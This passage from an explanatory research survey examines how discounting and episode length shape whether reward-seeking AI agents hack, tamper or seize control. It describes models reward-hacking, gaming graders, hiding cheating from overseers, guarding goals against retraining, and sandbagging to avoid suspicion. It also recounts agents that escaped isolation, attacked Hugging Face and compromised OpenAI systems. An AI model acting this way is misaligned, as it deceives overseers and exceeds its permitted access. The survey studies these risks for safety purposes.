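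In Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval, the supervisor rates a different action from the one the agent takes, which weakens the agent's influence over the rating. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that decoupling can't remove this influence entirely, because the supervisor must learn something about an action to judge it, and what they learn may affect their judgement.

A supervisor might instead wait for the results before judging each action, but their approval would then depend on later reward again, as it did in MONA's loan experiment. If the coding agent's supervisor sees an unusually high score on the next task and doesn't know why, they will approve of the step that loosened the script. Carroll and colleagues note that judging in hindsight can reward manipulation even over a horizon of one step. In their example, Bob, who uses a recommender, would approve of becoming a conspiracy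 theorist if he gave his rating only after the change.

### What a myopically trained agent may think about

Both sides accept that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls training myopic if the agent's feedback on an action doesn't include later reward. It calls an agent's cognition myopic, roughly, if the agent doesn't choose actions for the sake of later results, though it says that nobody has yet defined this precisely.

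An agent trained on immediate approval can still learn to make long-term plans. If its supervisor approves of whatever will lead to good results in a year, the agent can earn the most approval by working out what will happen in a year, even though it has never been rewarded for anything that happened later. In the game against their past selves, by contrast, the simple agents acquired long-term behaviour through population-based training without any thought about the future.

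Even an agent that cares only about its current episode might act as if it cared about later reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 reward in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. The agent should press it, unless it reasons that the agent in the previous episode thought exactly as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably did too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably also refrained, so it gets 0. The agent therefore refrains in order to get more reward in its current episode.

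The coding agent could reason in the same way. If it loosens the script for the next task, the agent in the previous task probably loosened the script for this one. On the game's scale, its score is 0 if both agents loosen the script and −1/2 if neither does. The same correlation led some of the Q-learning agents to cooperate, but the coding agent would be exploiting it deliberately. An agent that considered only what its actions cause would not be persuaded by this reasoning, because it cannot change what its predecessor did.

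An agent's uncertainty about which step it is on can have a similar effect. In a variation on the example, pressing the button still gives a reward of 1 but reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. The uncertain agent would refrain from pressing if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that it was past step 1,000.

Whether trained models will reason like this depends partly on the training method. A reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that ordinary reinforcement learning discourages such reasoning because it reinforces individual actions, and pressing the button always earns more in the episode where the agent presses it. The reader expected agents to cooperate with their past and future selves only if training selected whole agents, as population-based training does. The REINFORCE results in Krueger and colleagues' game fit this view, though the few Q-learning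 agents that kept cooperating are a partial exception.

Myopic training also does little about schemers, which are models that perform well in training because they want influence after release to pursue their own aims. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* concludes that rewarding a model's steps instead of its results does not change how strongly training selects for schemers, because a capable schemer will produce whatever steps the developers reward. In the coding example, a schemer would leave the script alone and receive full approval for as long as it expected that approval to determine whether the developers released it.

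## What changes when an agent's time preference is inconsistent?

An agent that plans to tamper next week will do so only if it still wants to when next week comes. An agent that discounts by a constant factor γ doesn't change its mind just because time has passed. Under some other kinds of discounting, an agent can prefer one plan today and a different one tomorrow without learning anything new. It may then keep putting off seizing its reward channel, or try to restrict what its later self can do.

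### Why a constant discount factor keeps plans stable

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, says a person may give a future pleasure more or less weight because of its date or because of its distance from the present. The date matters if, for example, someone values champagne more on 26 September because it is their birthday. A weight that depends on the date stays the same as the day approaches, but a weight that depends on distance changes, so the person may no longer want to follow their earlier plan.

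Suppose that in 1956 someone decides how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. The best division depends on the ratio of the weights they give the two years. If each year of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, the ratio is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person keeps to the plan. Strotz proves that no other way of discounting by delay guarantees this.

Many people seem to prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κt), can produce this reversal. With κ = 0.2 per day, the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3 when the first payment is 30 days away, but they are worth 100 and 91.7 when it is due. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95 per day values the $110 at 4.5% more than the $100 at both times.

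Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then much shallower. At κ = 0.2, a reward loses a sixth of its weight in the first step but keeps about 5% after 100 steps. If it lost a sixth of its remaining weight at every step, only about one part in 80 million would be left. A hyperbolic agent can therefore be impatient enough to want a quick hack now and patient enough to value control of its reward in the distant future.

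Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Plans stay stable in every environment only if the agent's weights for future dates remain proportional to the weights it gave those dates at the start. An episode with a fixed end meets this condition, because a reward at step 80 of 100 has the same weight whether the agent is at step 5 or step 50. A receding horizon violates it, because an agent that looks ten steps ahead gives no weight to a reward at step 20 when it is at step 5, but gives that reward full weight when it reaches step 15.

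An agent's plans can also change if its discount factor γ changes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. The agent starts with γ = 0.95 and plans to take the 110. One step later, its γ falls to 0.75 and it switches to the 100.

### Putting off a reward for ever

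Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a receding horizon never collects any reward. The agent can collect one reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows while it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it keeps waiting forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 plans to wait two steps and take 3/4, and does so.

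The first agent could do better if it knew that it would keep changing its mind. Lattimore and Hutter treat its later selves as separate players in a game, each choosing one action. They look for an equilibrium, a plan that no player would want to abandon if the others kept to it. In one equilibrium, the agent collects at the first odd-numbered step it reaches, and in the other, at the first even-numbered step. In both, a player waits if the next one will collect and otherwise collects. The first player does best under the even-numbered plan, which yields 2/3.

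They prove that such a plan always exists under mild conditions, but there may be several, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent's selves will settle on. Finding one can also be hard. Gan and colleagues prove that for some problems with a changing γ, the time needed to check whether a given first action belongs to any equilibrium grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Slight inconsistency does little damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, cannot be much larger than the sum of the step-to-step changes in its weights. Rounding errors in γ, for example, won't make an agent put off a large reward forever.

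### A simulated agent that procrastinates

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent with different kinds of discounting. The agent, AIμ, is a relative of Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI that already knows how its environment works. It has nothing to learn, which isolates the effect of discounting. At each step, a search program looked up to ten steps ahead for the agent's best plan.

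The agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or go without reward for five steps and get 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always waiting for the large one earned 33,000.

| Discounting | What the agent did | Steps at which it reversed its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Constant γ, 0.4 or less | Took the small reward | 0 |
| Constant γ, 0.5 | Switched between the two | 0 |
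| Constant γ, 0.6 or more | Waited for the large reward | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Planned to wait, but took the small reward | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, ten other values of κ from 1 to 3 | Always took the small reward or always waited | 0 |
| Power | Took the small reward at first, waited later | 0 |

At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then spend six steps getting the large one. It never began those six steps, and it earned 792.

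Power discounting gives a reward at step t a weight of t^(−1.01), whatever the agent's age. This meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so the agent keeps to its plans, but it also becomes more far-sighted with age. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then sometimes waited for the larger one, and finally always waited, earning a total of 15,412. A sudden change in behaviour therefore needn't mean that an agent has changed its plan. An agent like this could work honestly for a long time and then start to seize control of its reward at the time it had planned from the start.

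The values of κ are hard to trust. A larger κ means steeper discounting, but Lamont and colleagues report that agents with κ above 1.8 waited and those below it didn't. By their formula, an agent with κ = 1.8 should value setting out immediately for the 1,000 at about 100 and taking the small reward first at about 89, so it shouldn't procrastinate. The simulation illustrates procrastination well, but it isn't good evidence of which discount rates cause it.

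### Present bias in the three-choice model

Economists often replace the hyperbolic formula with a simpler one called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Reward now has a weight of 1, and reward t steps later has a weight of βδᵗ. An agent with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.95 is present-biased because it gives reward at the next step a weight of only 0.19, while each further step of delay reduces the weight by just 5%.

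In this example, the agent has the payoffs of the three-choice model and wrongly expects to keep its plans. At first, it can choose only between honest work and the quick hack. Hacking today gains it 2, but the monitor has a 1/2 chance of catching it, in which case it would lose all its later honest reward. That reward is worth 0.2 × 0.95/0.05 = 3.8 today, so the expected loss is 1.9. This is less than the gain, so the agent hacks.

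The agent doesn't want to hack tomorrow, though, because seen from today, that hack would gain 0.38 and lose about 1.8. So it plans to hack once and work honestly from then on. But when tomorrow comes, the gain is immediate and again worth 2, so it hacks again, and it continues until the monitor catches it. An agent with a constant γ of 0.95 would work honestly throughout.

Now let the agent seize control as well. The table compares its plans with those of the constant-γ agent.

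| Today | From tomorrow | Value to the present-biased agent | Value with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 4.8 | 20.0 |
| Hack | Work, if not caught | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| Hack | Seize, if not caught | 6.4 | 20.0 |
| Seize | Continue | 7.2 | 35.8 |
| Work | Seize | 7.8 | 35.1 |

The agent with γ = 0.95 starts its seizure immediately. The present-biased agent prefers to work today and start tomorrow. Working today earns it 1 now, and the delay reduces the value of the seizure by 5%, a loss of only 0.36 to this agent. It makes the same comparison every day, so it never starts.

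The agent also stops hacking. It expects to start seizing control of its reward tomorrow, and it would lose that chance if the monitor caught it hacking today. This risk outweighs the gain of 2 from hacking, so the agent works honestly every day. It would hack daily if it had no plan to seize control.

The agent would stop being honest if it learned that someone would tonight remove its opportunity to tamper, because it could no longer plan to start tomorrow. Starting now would be worth 7.2 and the best alternative 4.9, so it would start. A developer who announced a repair in advance could therefore trigger the attempt that the repair was meant to prevent.

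The result also depends on β. Above about 0.56, the agent seizes control immediately, and below about 0.12, it hacks. It procrastinates only between these values.

### Agents that foresee their change of mind

According to Strotz, people who recognise that they won't keep their plans can either choose the best plan among those they will carry out, or bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him up. Strotz bound himself by taking his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, despite the lost interest. People who don't recognise the problem do neither.

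Suppose the present-biased agent does recognise it and has only the quick hack available. It still hacks today, since its expected loss from the risk of getting caught is at most 1.9, whatever it does later. But it now expects to hack every day, which makes its future worth less to it. Removing all later opportunities to hack would raise the value of its situation from 3.5 to 4.9, so it would give up as much as 1.4 of today's reward to remove them. Strotz describes a similar attitude in army recruits who wanted the security of military life, but not right away. The army attracted them by offering leave starting the day they enlisted.

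Self-knowledge has a worse effect when the agent can seize control, because the agent then acts within five steps instead of waiting forever, as it would if it misjudged itself. It still prefers starting tomorrow to starting today, and would accept a delay of up to five steps. But it values starting now at 7.17, slightly more than starting in six steps, which it values at 7.13. In equilibrium, a later self starts a seizure at every sixth step if no earlier self has, so the agent never waits more than five steps.

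The agent still most prefers to start the seizure tomorrow, and it would give up as much as 0.64 today to guarantee this instead of having to start at once. One way to get the guarantee is to change its own reward. If the reward for honest work tomorrow were slightly less than 0.36 instead of 1, its later self would start the seizure on schedule. In the version without seizure, the agent could keep its later self honest by lowering the reward for later hacks from 3 to just under 2.9.

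Both changes count as reward tampering because they interfere with the process that produces the reward. The motive is unusual, since the agent lowers its possible rewards instead of raising them. It expects never to receive the lower reward, because its later self will avoid the action that now yields less. A designer might welcome the second change.

The agent could also correct its present bias directly, so that from tomorrow it discounted by a constant 0.95. This correction would make it honest if only the quick hack were available, but if it could seize control, the correction would make it start doing so tomorrow.

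A later self that disliked such a change would try to undo it, so the agent has a reason to make it hard to reverse. That could also stop developers from reversing it. But Strotz thinks people bind themselves less often than the theory suggests because they are uncertain about the future and want to keep their options open. An agent that was uncertain about its future would have the same reason not to bind itself.

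An agent that is impatient now may also restrict the choices of its more patient later self. In another example from Gan and colleagues, an agent has γ = 0.1 now but will have γ = 0.8 from the next step on. Unless prevented, its later self would accept a step with no reward to get more afterwards. The present self doesn't want this, so it takes a reward of 4 and moves to a state that gives a reward of 3 at every step, where its later self will choose to stay.

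### How much the self-modification theorems prove

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite the function they use to score outcomes. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace this function with one that always gives the top score. Like the gridworld agent that protects its reward function, the program doesn't replace the function if it foresees the effects and judges them by its current function.

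They prove that an agent of this kind makes only harmless changes to itself. Its later choices are as good, by its original scoring function, as those it would have made without the changes. They note that the agent could still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

In a related proof, Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, concludes that an agent will not choose to change its scoring function or its discounting. Both results assume a constant γ, and Hibbard's proof shows why. Hibbard supposes that some change to the agent looks better than no change, then cancels the immediate reward and the factor γ from both sides of the comparison. This leaves the comparison the agent would make at the next step, so the change must look better then too. But the unchanged agent already picks whatever looks best at that step, which is a contradiction.

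An agent with present bias compares two future rewards differently as they get closer. Now, it values a reward two steps away at 95% of the same reward one step away. At the next step, it will value the later reward at only 19% of the earlier one. A change can therefore look good to the agent now because it would otherwise make a choice at the next step that is bad by its current preferences.

So the theorems don't establish whether a present-biased agent would modify itself. Strotz and Lattimore and Hutter give good reasons to expect an agent that foresees its inconsistency to limit its later choices if it can do so without giving up much. The further claim that it might do this by changing its reward follows in the three-choice model, but none of these authors proves it in general or tests it with a trained agent.

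A constant discount factor doesn't make self-modification entirely safe. But if an agent's only departure from perfect rationality is a constant γ that is too low, the ability to self-modify doesn't make its performance any worse over time (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020, *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*). Its later selves are just as impatient as it is, so they agree with its plans.

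The result is different if the agent sometimes chooses actions slightly worse than the best one. Suppose its choices can lose it up to ε in discounted value. A loss that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) as much at the start, so the agent may turn itself into something that loses as much as ε/γ^(t−1) from that step on. For ε = 0.01, this limit reaches everything the agent could still gain after 66 steps if γ = 0.9, and after about 917 steps if γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents would do so badly, but they do show that an impatient agent has less reason to care what it turns into.

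### Signs of hyperbolic discounting in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), language models chose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Across several models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as model size increased, while the exponential curve fitted worse.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. The models' preferences also varied with the context. Reasoning in writing before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more present-biased, but made one with 8 billion more patient.

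In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a 4-billion-parameter model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and gave it a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Such answers may not reflect any settled time preference.

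Even a perfect hyperbolic fit would not show that a model reverses its plans. Its discount weights might depend on a reward's date rather than on how far away the reward is, as with power discounting, and then the model would keep to its plans. To check, a researcher would have to offer the model the same choice again once the earlier payment was due. These choices were also about hypothetical money, which a model may treat differently from its own reward.

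## Over what span do language models that seek reward count it?

The discount factor used to train a language model is also weak evidence of how the model weighs its own later reward. Developers often give a single reward at the end of a training episode, such as a score for a finished program, and that reward applies to every action in the episode.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, discounting doesn't change which behaviour is best unless the model can finish sooner. The end of the episode mostly determines how far ahead training gives the model a reason to look, but the model's actual horizon depends on the goals it has learned.

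### Two concepts of an episode

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* distinguishes intuitive episodes from incentivised ones. An intuitive episode is the natural-seeming unit that developers have in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, with a reward at the end. The incentivised episode is the period after an action during which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode lasts six months at most, because training can't penalise a model for ignoring anything further away. It may be much shorter.

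What developers call an episode can differ, without their noticing, from the incentivised episode, which is the span over which training improves the model's results. A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a developer might call each prediction an episode. But the computation for one token also feeds into the predictions of later tokens, and training adjusts it to improve those too, so the incentivised episode is longer than one token. Selection among whole agents, as in population-based training, can lengthen it further.

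Carlsmith counts a consequence as part of the incentivised episode only if it has happened by the time it influences training. A supervisor's forecast of later consequences therefore doesn't lengthen the episode, even though training on immediate approval can teach a model to plan far ahead.

A model can also acquire goals that extend past the incentivised episode without any such forecast. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. A model that wants as many coins as possible over all time could score as well as one that cares only about the next ten minutes, and training might produce the first goal because it is simpler. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which never selected people for how their actions would affect the world a trillion years later, although some people care about such effects.

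### When a whole deployment is one episode

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. Such an episode may not match a single transcript of a model's work. If developers ask a model to check its own work and reward the check separately, the check is a separate episode even though it directly follows the work. If several copies of a model write parts of a program and share one score, all their work belongs to one episode.

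Whether seizing control is worthwhile can depend on how much work counts toward the same reward. Suppose the agent in the three-choice model does 100 tasks of ten steps each, without discounting. If each task is its own episode, the agent has no reason to start a seizure that takes 20 steps. If all the tasks form one episode of 1,000 steps, seizing control at the start is worth 4,900, compared with about 1,003 for working honestly and hacking at the end. Mallen similarly argues that a language model that expects its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to have time to take over, but a model that treats its entire deployment as a single episode might.

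A deployed model may not receive any reward, so its behaviour depends on which episode it believes it is in. Mallen describes models that always act as if they might still be in training, however strong the evidence against it. Training may favour these models, because a model that wrongly concluded that training was over might stop trying and score worse. The models Mallen describes would probably assume that their current episode resembles their training episodes, so longer training episodes would also lengthen their horizon in deployment.

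### Models that seek return, reward or influence

Mallen calls models fitness-seekers if they pursue high scores or something close to them, such as being chosen for deployment. Three kinds differ in how far ahead they look. The last column of the table shows how an idealised model of each kind would respond if it were offered maximum reward now but knew that developers would then withdraw the model.

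| What the model seeks | What it cares about | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the action | The reward that will reinforce its current action | Accepts |
| Reward on the episode | The reward that all actions in the episode share | Accepts |
| Influence in deployment | Continuing to shape what the deployed model does | Declines |

When an episode has a single reward at its end, models that seek return on the action behave the same way as models that seek reward on the episode. Even with several rewards, a model's successive actions don't necessarily conflict. If γ is constant, the plan that gives the highest return on the current action also gives the highest return on the next one, for the same reason that an agent with constant discounting doesn't change its plan as time passes.

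The difference matters if a model can take control of its rewards. Suppose this requires three risky actions, and only the last gives the model the power to set all the rewards. A model that cares only about its current action has no reason to reward the first two once it reaches the last. If it foresees this, it has no reason to take the risks at the start. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because rewarding the earlier actions would take almost no effort. Even a slight concern for them could be enough to make the plan work.

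MONA can encourage a model to seek reward for single actions. Mallen suggests that developers could train a model this way and then stop adding the overseer's approval when they deploy it. Each action's return would again equal the final reward, so the model would still work towards long-term results in ordinary tasks. It would be less likely to take over, because a single action can achieve little. Mallen considers such a model less plausible if each action is a single token, because that leaves little room to reason about the return.

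A model that seeks influence may give up reward to remain in use. Training can favour this directly, because many algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Suppose a safe option already earns enough to reach that limit, and a gamble has a one in ten chance of earning 100 times as much. The gamble has ten times the expected return, so a model that seeks return would take it. But the gamble strengthens the model's behaviour only one time in ten, so a model that seeks influence would choose the safe option.

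Influence-seekers resemble schemers but usually have shorter horizons. Mallen expects them to care about influence until the next round of selection or the end of their deployment, whereas a schemer would more typically care about influence over decades.

### Why impatient models may be easier to catch

A model that seeks reward only in its current episode has little reason to hide. Retraining it afterwards doesn't reduce the reward it has already secured, and it gains nothing by waiting for a better opportunity in a later episode. Mallen therefore expects such models to make visible attempts to take control of their reward well before they are capable of taking over.

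Developers could look for these models with what Mallen calls honest tests. They would give a model real control of its weights and training in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it set its own reward to the maximum. The main difficulty is that a model may leave its reward alone because it expects developers to interrupt the test and train against its behaviour, so leaving it alone isn't good evidence of honesty.

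Discarding the models that fail such a test can raise the share of patient models among those that remain. Suppose developers start with 100 candidate models, of which 80 are impatient and seek reward on the episode, ten are patient and hide their aims, and ten are honest. Each test exposes about half of the remaining impatient models and none of the others. If developers discard every exposed model, about ten of each kind are left after three rounds. The share of patient models has then risen from 10% to a third, and the tests can't distinguish them from the honest ones.

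Retraining the models that fail could have a similar effect. A model might learn to distrust honest tests, or to seek influence instead of immediate reward. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a follow-up from Redwood Research, Mallen argues that developers who reward a model for hacking throughout training but require it to look aligned at inspection implicitly select for models that balance hacking with looking aligned, and that such models are likely to have longer-term aims. Mallen calls the analysis speculative, and it assumes that retraining conceals the problem instead of removing it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some high-quality checks out of training and by finding out why an intervention improved a model's behaviour.

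A model may also become more patient after its release. Mallen worries that one copy of a short-sighted model could adopt an ambitious long-term goal and pass it on through shared notes or memory. That copy would have a reason to spread its goal, while copies that want only their current reward have little reason to make later copies want the same. Mallen suggests precautions such as monitoring communication between copies and dividing work into smaller tasks. For example, developers could ask an agent to improve one part of a training process with a small budget instead of asking it to advance AI capabilities in general. Smaller tasks would shorten the span over which the agent could expect reward, but also make the copies less effective at working together.

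### Reward in this episode or in all of them

An on-episode reward seeker wants reward only in its current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also wants it in other episodes, perhaps including those of every other copy of the model. The difference shows when an action would raise reward in later episodes but lower it in the current one.

A model might cheat on a task and then be asked to report honestly what it did, with a separate reward of 1 for an accurate report. If it admits the cheating, developers will fix the flaw that would otherwise let it earn an extra 0.2 in each later task. An on-episode reward seeker confesses because it cares only about the reward for the report. A beyond-episode reward seeker hides the cheating if it expects more than five later tasks with the same flaw.

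Language models may start training wanting reward for all their copies, because they may see those copies as one individual. Texts about AI usually describe them that way, under one name, and developers often try to give them a consistent character. Reinforcement learning can then weaken that preference when episodes interact, because a model that helps another copy with its task or leaves clues for later episodes puts in effort that earns no reward in its own episode. If episodes never interact, training may do little to weaken it.

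A beyond-episode reward seeker might act like an on-episode one during training so that training doesn't change what it wants, a strategy researchers call goal-guarding. It would temporarily accept less reward across episodes. To do this, it has to understand its training and plan around it. It also has to resist easy opportunities to help other copies. A model that wanted something unobtainable in training, such as a world full of paperclips, wouldn't face those opportunities.

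One analysis from 2026 tentatively assigns these chances to the three kinds of reward seeker in the near future:

| Kind of reward seeker | Chance |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |

These probabilities assume that the model is one of the three kinds, so they don't measure how likely it is to seek reward at all. On-episode seekers get the highest probability because near-term models will probably be poor at goal-guarding, their idea of themselves seems easy to change, and some of their training episodes will probably interact. But the two beyond-episode kinds together are almost as likely.

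The similarity that makes it easy for training to narrow a model's aim could also make it easy for the aim to broaden again after release. Inspection may also favour models that guard their goals, since models that seek reward only within the episode have no reason to try to pass it. A broad aim can still be short-term if a model wants reward for all its copies, but only today. Such a model would have no reason to protect its aim from later training.

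There is little experimental evidence that language models seek reward beyond the current episode. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to hack rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector without making this obvious. Nobody would use the detector on the model's current episode, so if it was pursuing reward, any benefit had to come later. This is closer to lasting interference with the reward channel than an ordinary coding hack is, but the model had learned to hack in an experiment designed to produce hacking.

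### Measuring how much a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' behaviour depends on what they believe their grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, couldn't rely on stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a model might not believe the prompt or might recognise that it was being tested.

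Instead, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then tends to write code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model follows the grader over the users. The grader and the users have to disagree, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

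Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferred style more strongly, though the increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

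In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
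|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training on hackable tasks had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated by changing the tests for its code. On one style choice, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for this version. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 to 15 points.

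Breaking the promise would help the model within the same task without changing the grader, so it is closest to a quick hack in the broad sense, not tampering or an attempt at lasting control. Højmark and colleagues also don't separate models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it in order to avoid retraining. An on-episode seeker, an influence-seeker and a schemer could all break the promise. To find out how far ahead a model counts reward, researchers would have to make the present grader's score conflict with later reward, for example by teaching one copy of the model that a lower score now leads to higher scores in later tasks.

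Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks and tracked change over time in only one training run. They also describe a case from Anthropic's testing in which a model found the correct answers without permission but submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Giving up some score to avoid detection isn't clear evidence of patience, because an on-episode seeker would do the same if it thought detection could cancel its current score.

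### Models that chase a visible score

Many agents can see a number that stands for success, such as an account balance or a sales target. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment with a display of this kind. The models learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of their real task, and did the same in kinds of task they hadn't trained on. When Che and Wu changed which actions raised the displayed payoff, the models' behaviour changed accordingly. Models trained without the display stayed honest.

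The training tasks were about money and had nothing to do with safety, but whenever the display rewarded an unsafe action, the models abandoned a safe one that they otherwise always took. They went back to the safe action when Che and Wu hid the display. The effect appeared in models of different sizes and families.

This is reward hacking with an immediate benefit, because the models follow the display instead of taking control of it. Their return to safe behaviour is also more consistent with a habit triggered by the display than with a plan to secure reward in later episodes. A patient reward seeker might have kept looking for the payoff after the display disappeared. But the models never had to choose between a payoff now and a larger one in a later episode, so the experiment can't rule out a longer horizon.

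Other training experiments also produce mainly quick hacks. The models that Africa and Ting trained to grade themselves gained from inflated grades in the same round. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on various hackable coding tasks. Both models learned to hack and also hacked tasks with a different structure. They showed little sign of misalignment beyond seeking success or reward where it was fairly easy to get. These results give no evidence of lasting control or of a benefit beyond the episode.

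### Agents that investigated their own scoring

A more complicated case, the largest documented outside a designed experiment, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

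An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's tasks had no valid solution. Many of the agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found a general way to produce the required answers. They could have submitted these immediately and received full marks. But they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. This was the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack, according to a short summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

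The agents chose a much slower hack over a quick one because they expected someone to check. Similarly, in the three-choice model, a better monitor makes hacking less attractive but does nothing to prevent a seizure. Monitoring, or even the belief in it, can therefore lead an agent to tamper more ambitiously.

This was a sustained attempt to tamper with the reward channel. Some agents altered parts of their own transcripts, though Wijk and colleagues found only small trials of this, in about 7% of the transcripts. The attempt fell short of a lasting takeover of the channel, because the agents mainly sought passing scores on their existing tasks rather than a continuing stream of reward. Many runs stopped suddenly on 12 July, so nobody knows what they would have achieved. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, and this continued after the period Wijk and colleagues studied.

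Some of the benefits clearly went beyond an agent's own episode, assuming each agent's task was scored separately. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Others arranged for information about the scoring to reach the group after their own runs had ended. Some took part in experiments that might ruin their own chances but would help the other agents.

A beyond-episode reward seeker might make these sacrifices. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 100 other copies by one percentage point each. The group would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain one. An agent that wants reward for every copy would accept this trade, while one that cares only about its own episode would refuse.

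But many of the agents had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and told some that they had already spoiled their chances of a valid score. An agent that seeks reward only within the current episode loses nothing by helping if it has no chance of passing. The most informative cases would be agents that gave up a good chance of passing.

Other explanations don't involve reward. OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations, and the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help peers. The incident therefore shows agents working for benefits outside their own episodes, but it doesn't show that they valued reward outside those episodes.

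About 95% of the agents were copies of one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so other models might behave differently. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which could have made the studied agents' reasoning look more charitable or their cooperation more impressive than it was. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

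### Longer tasks and longer horizons

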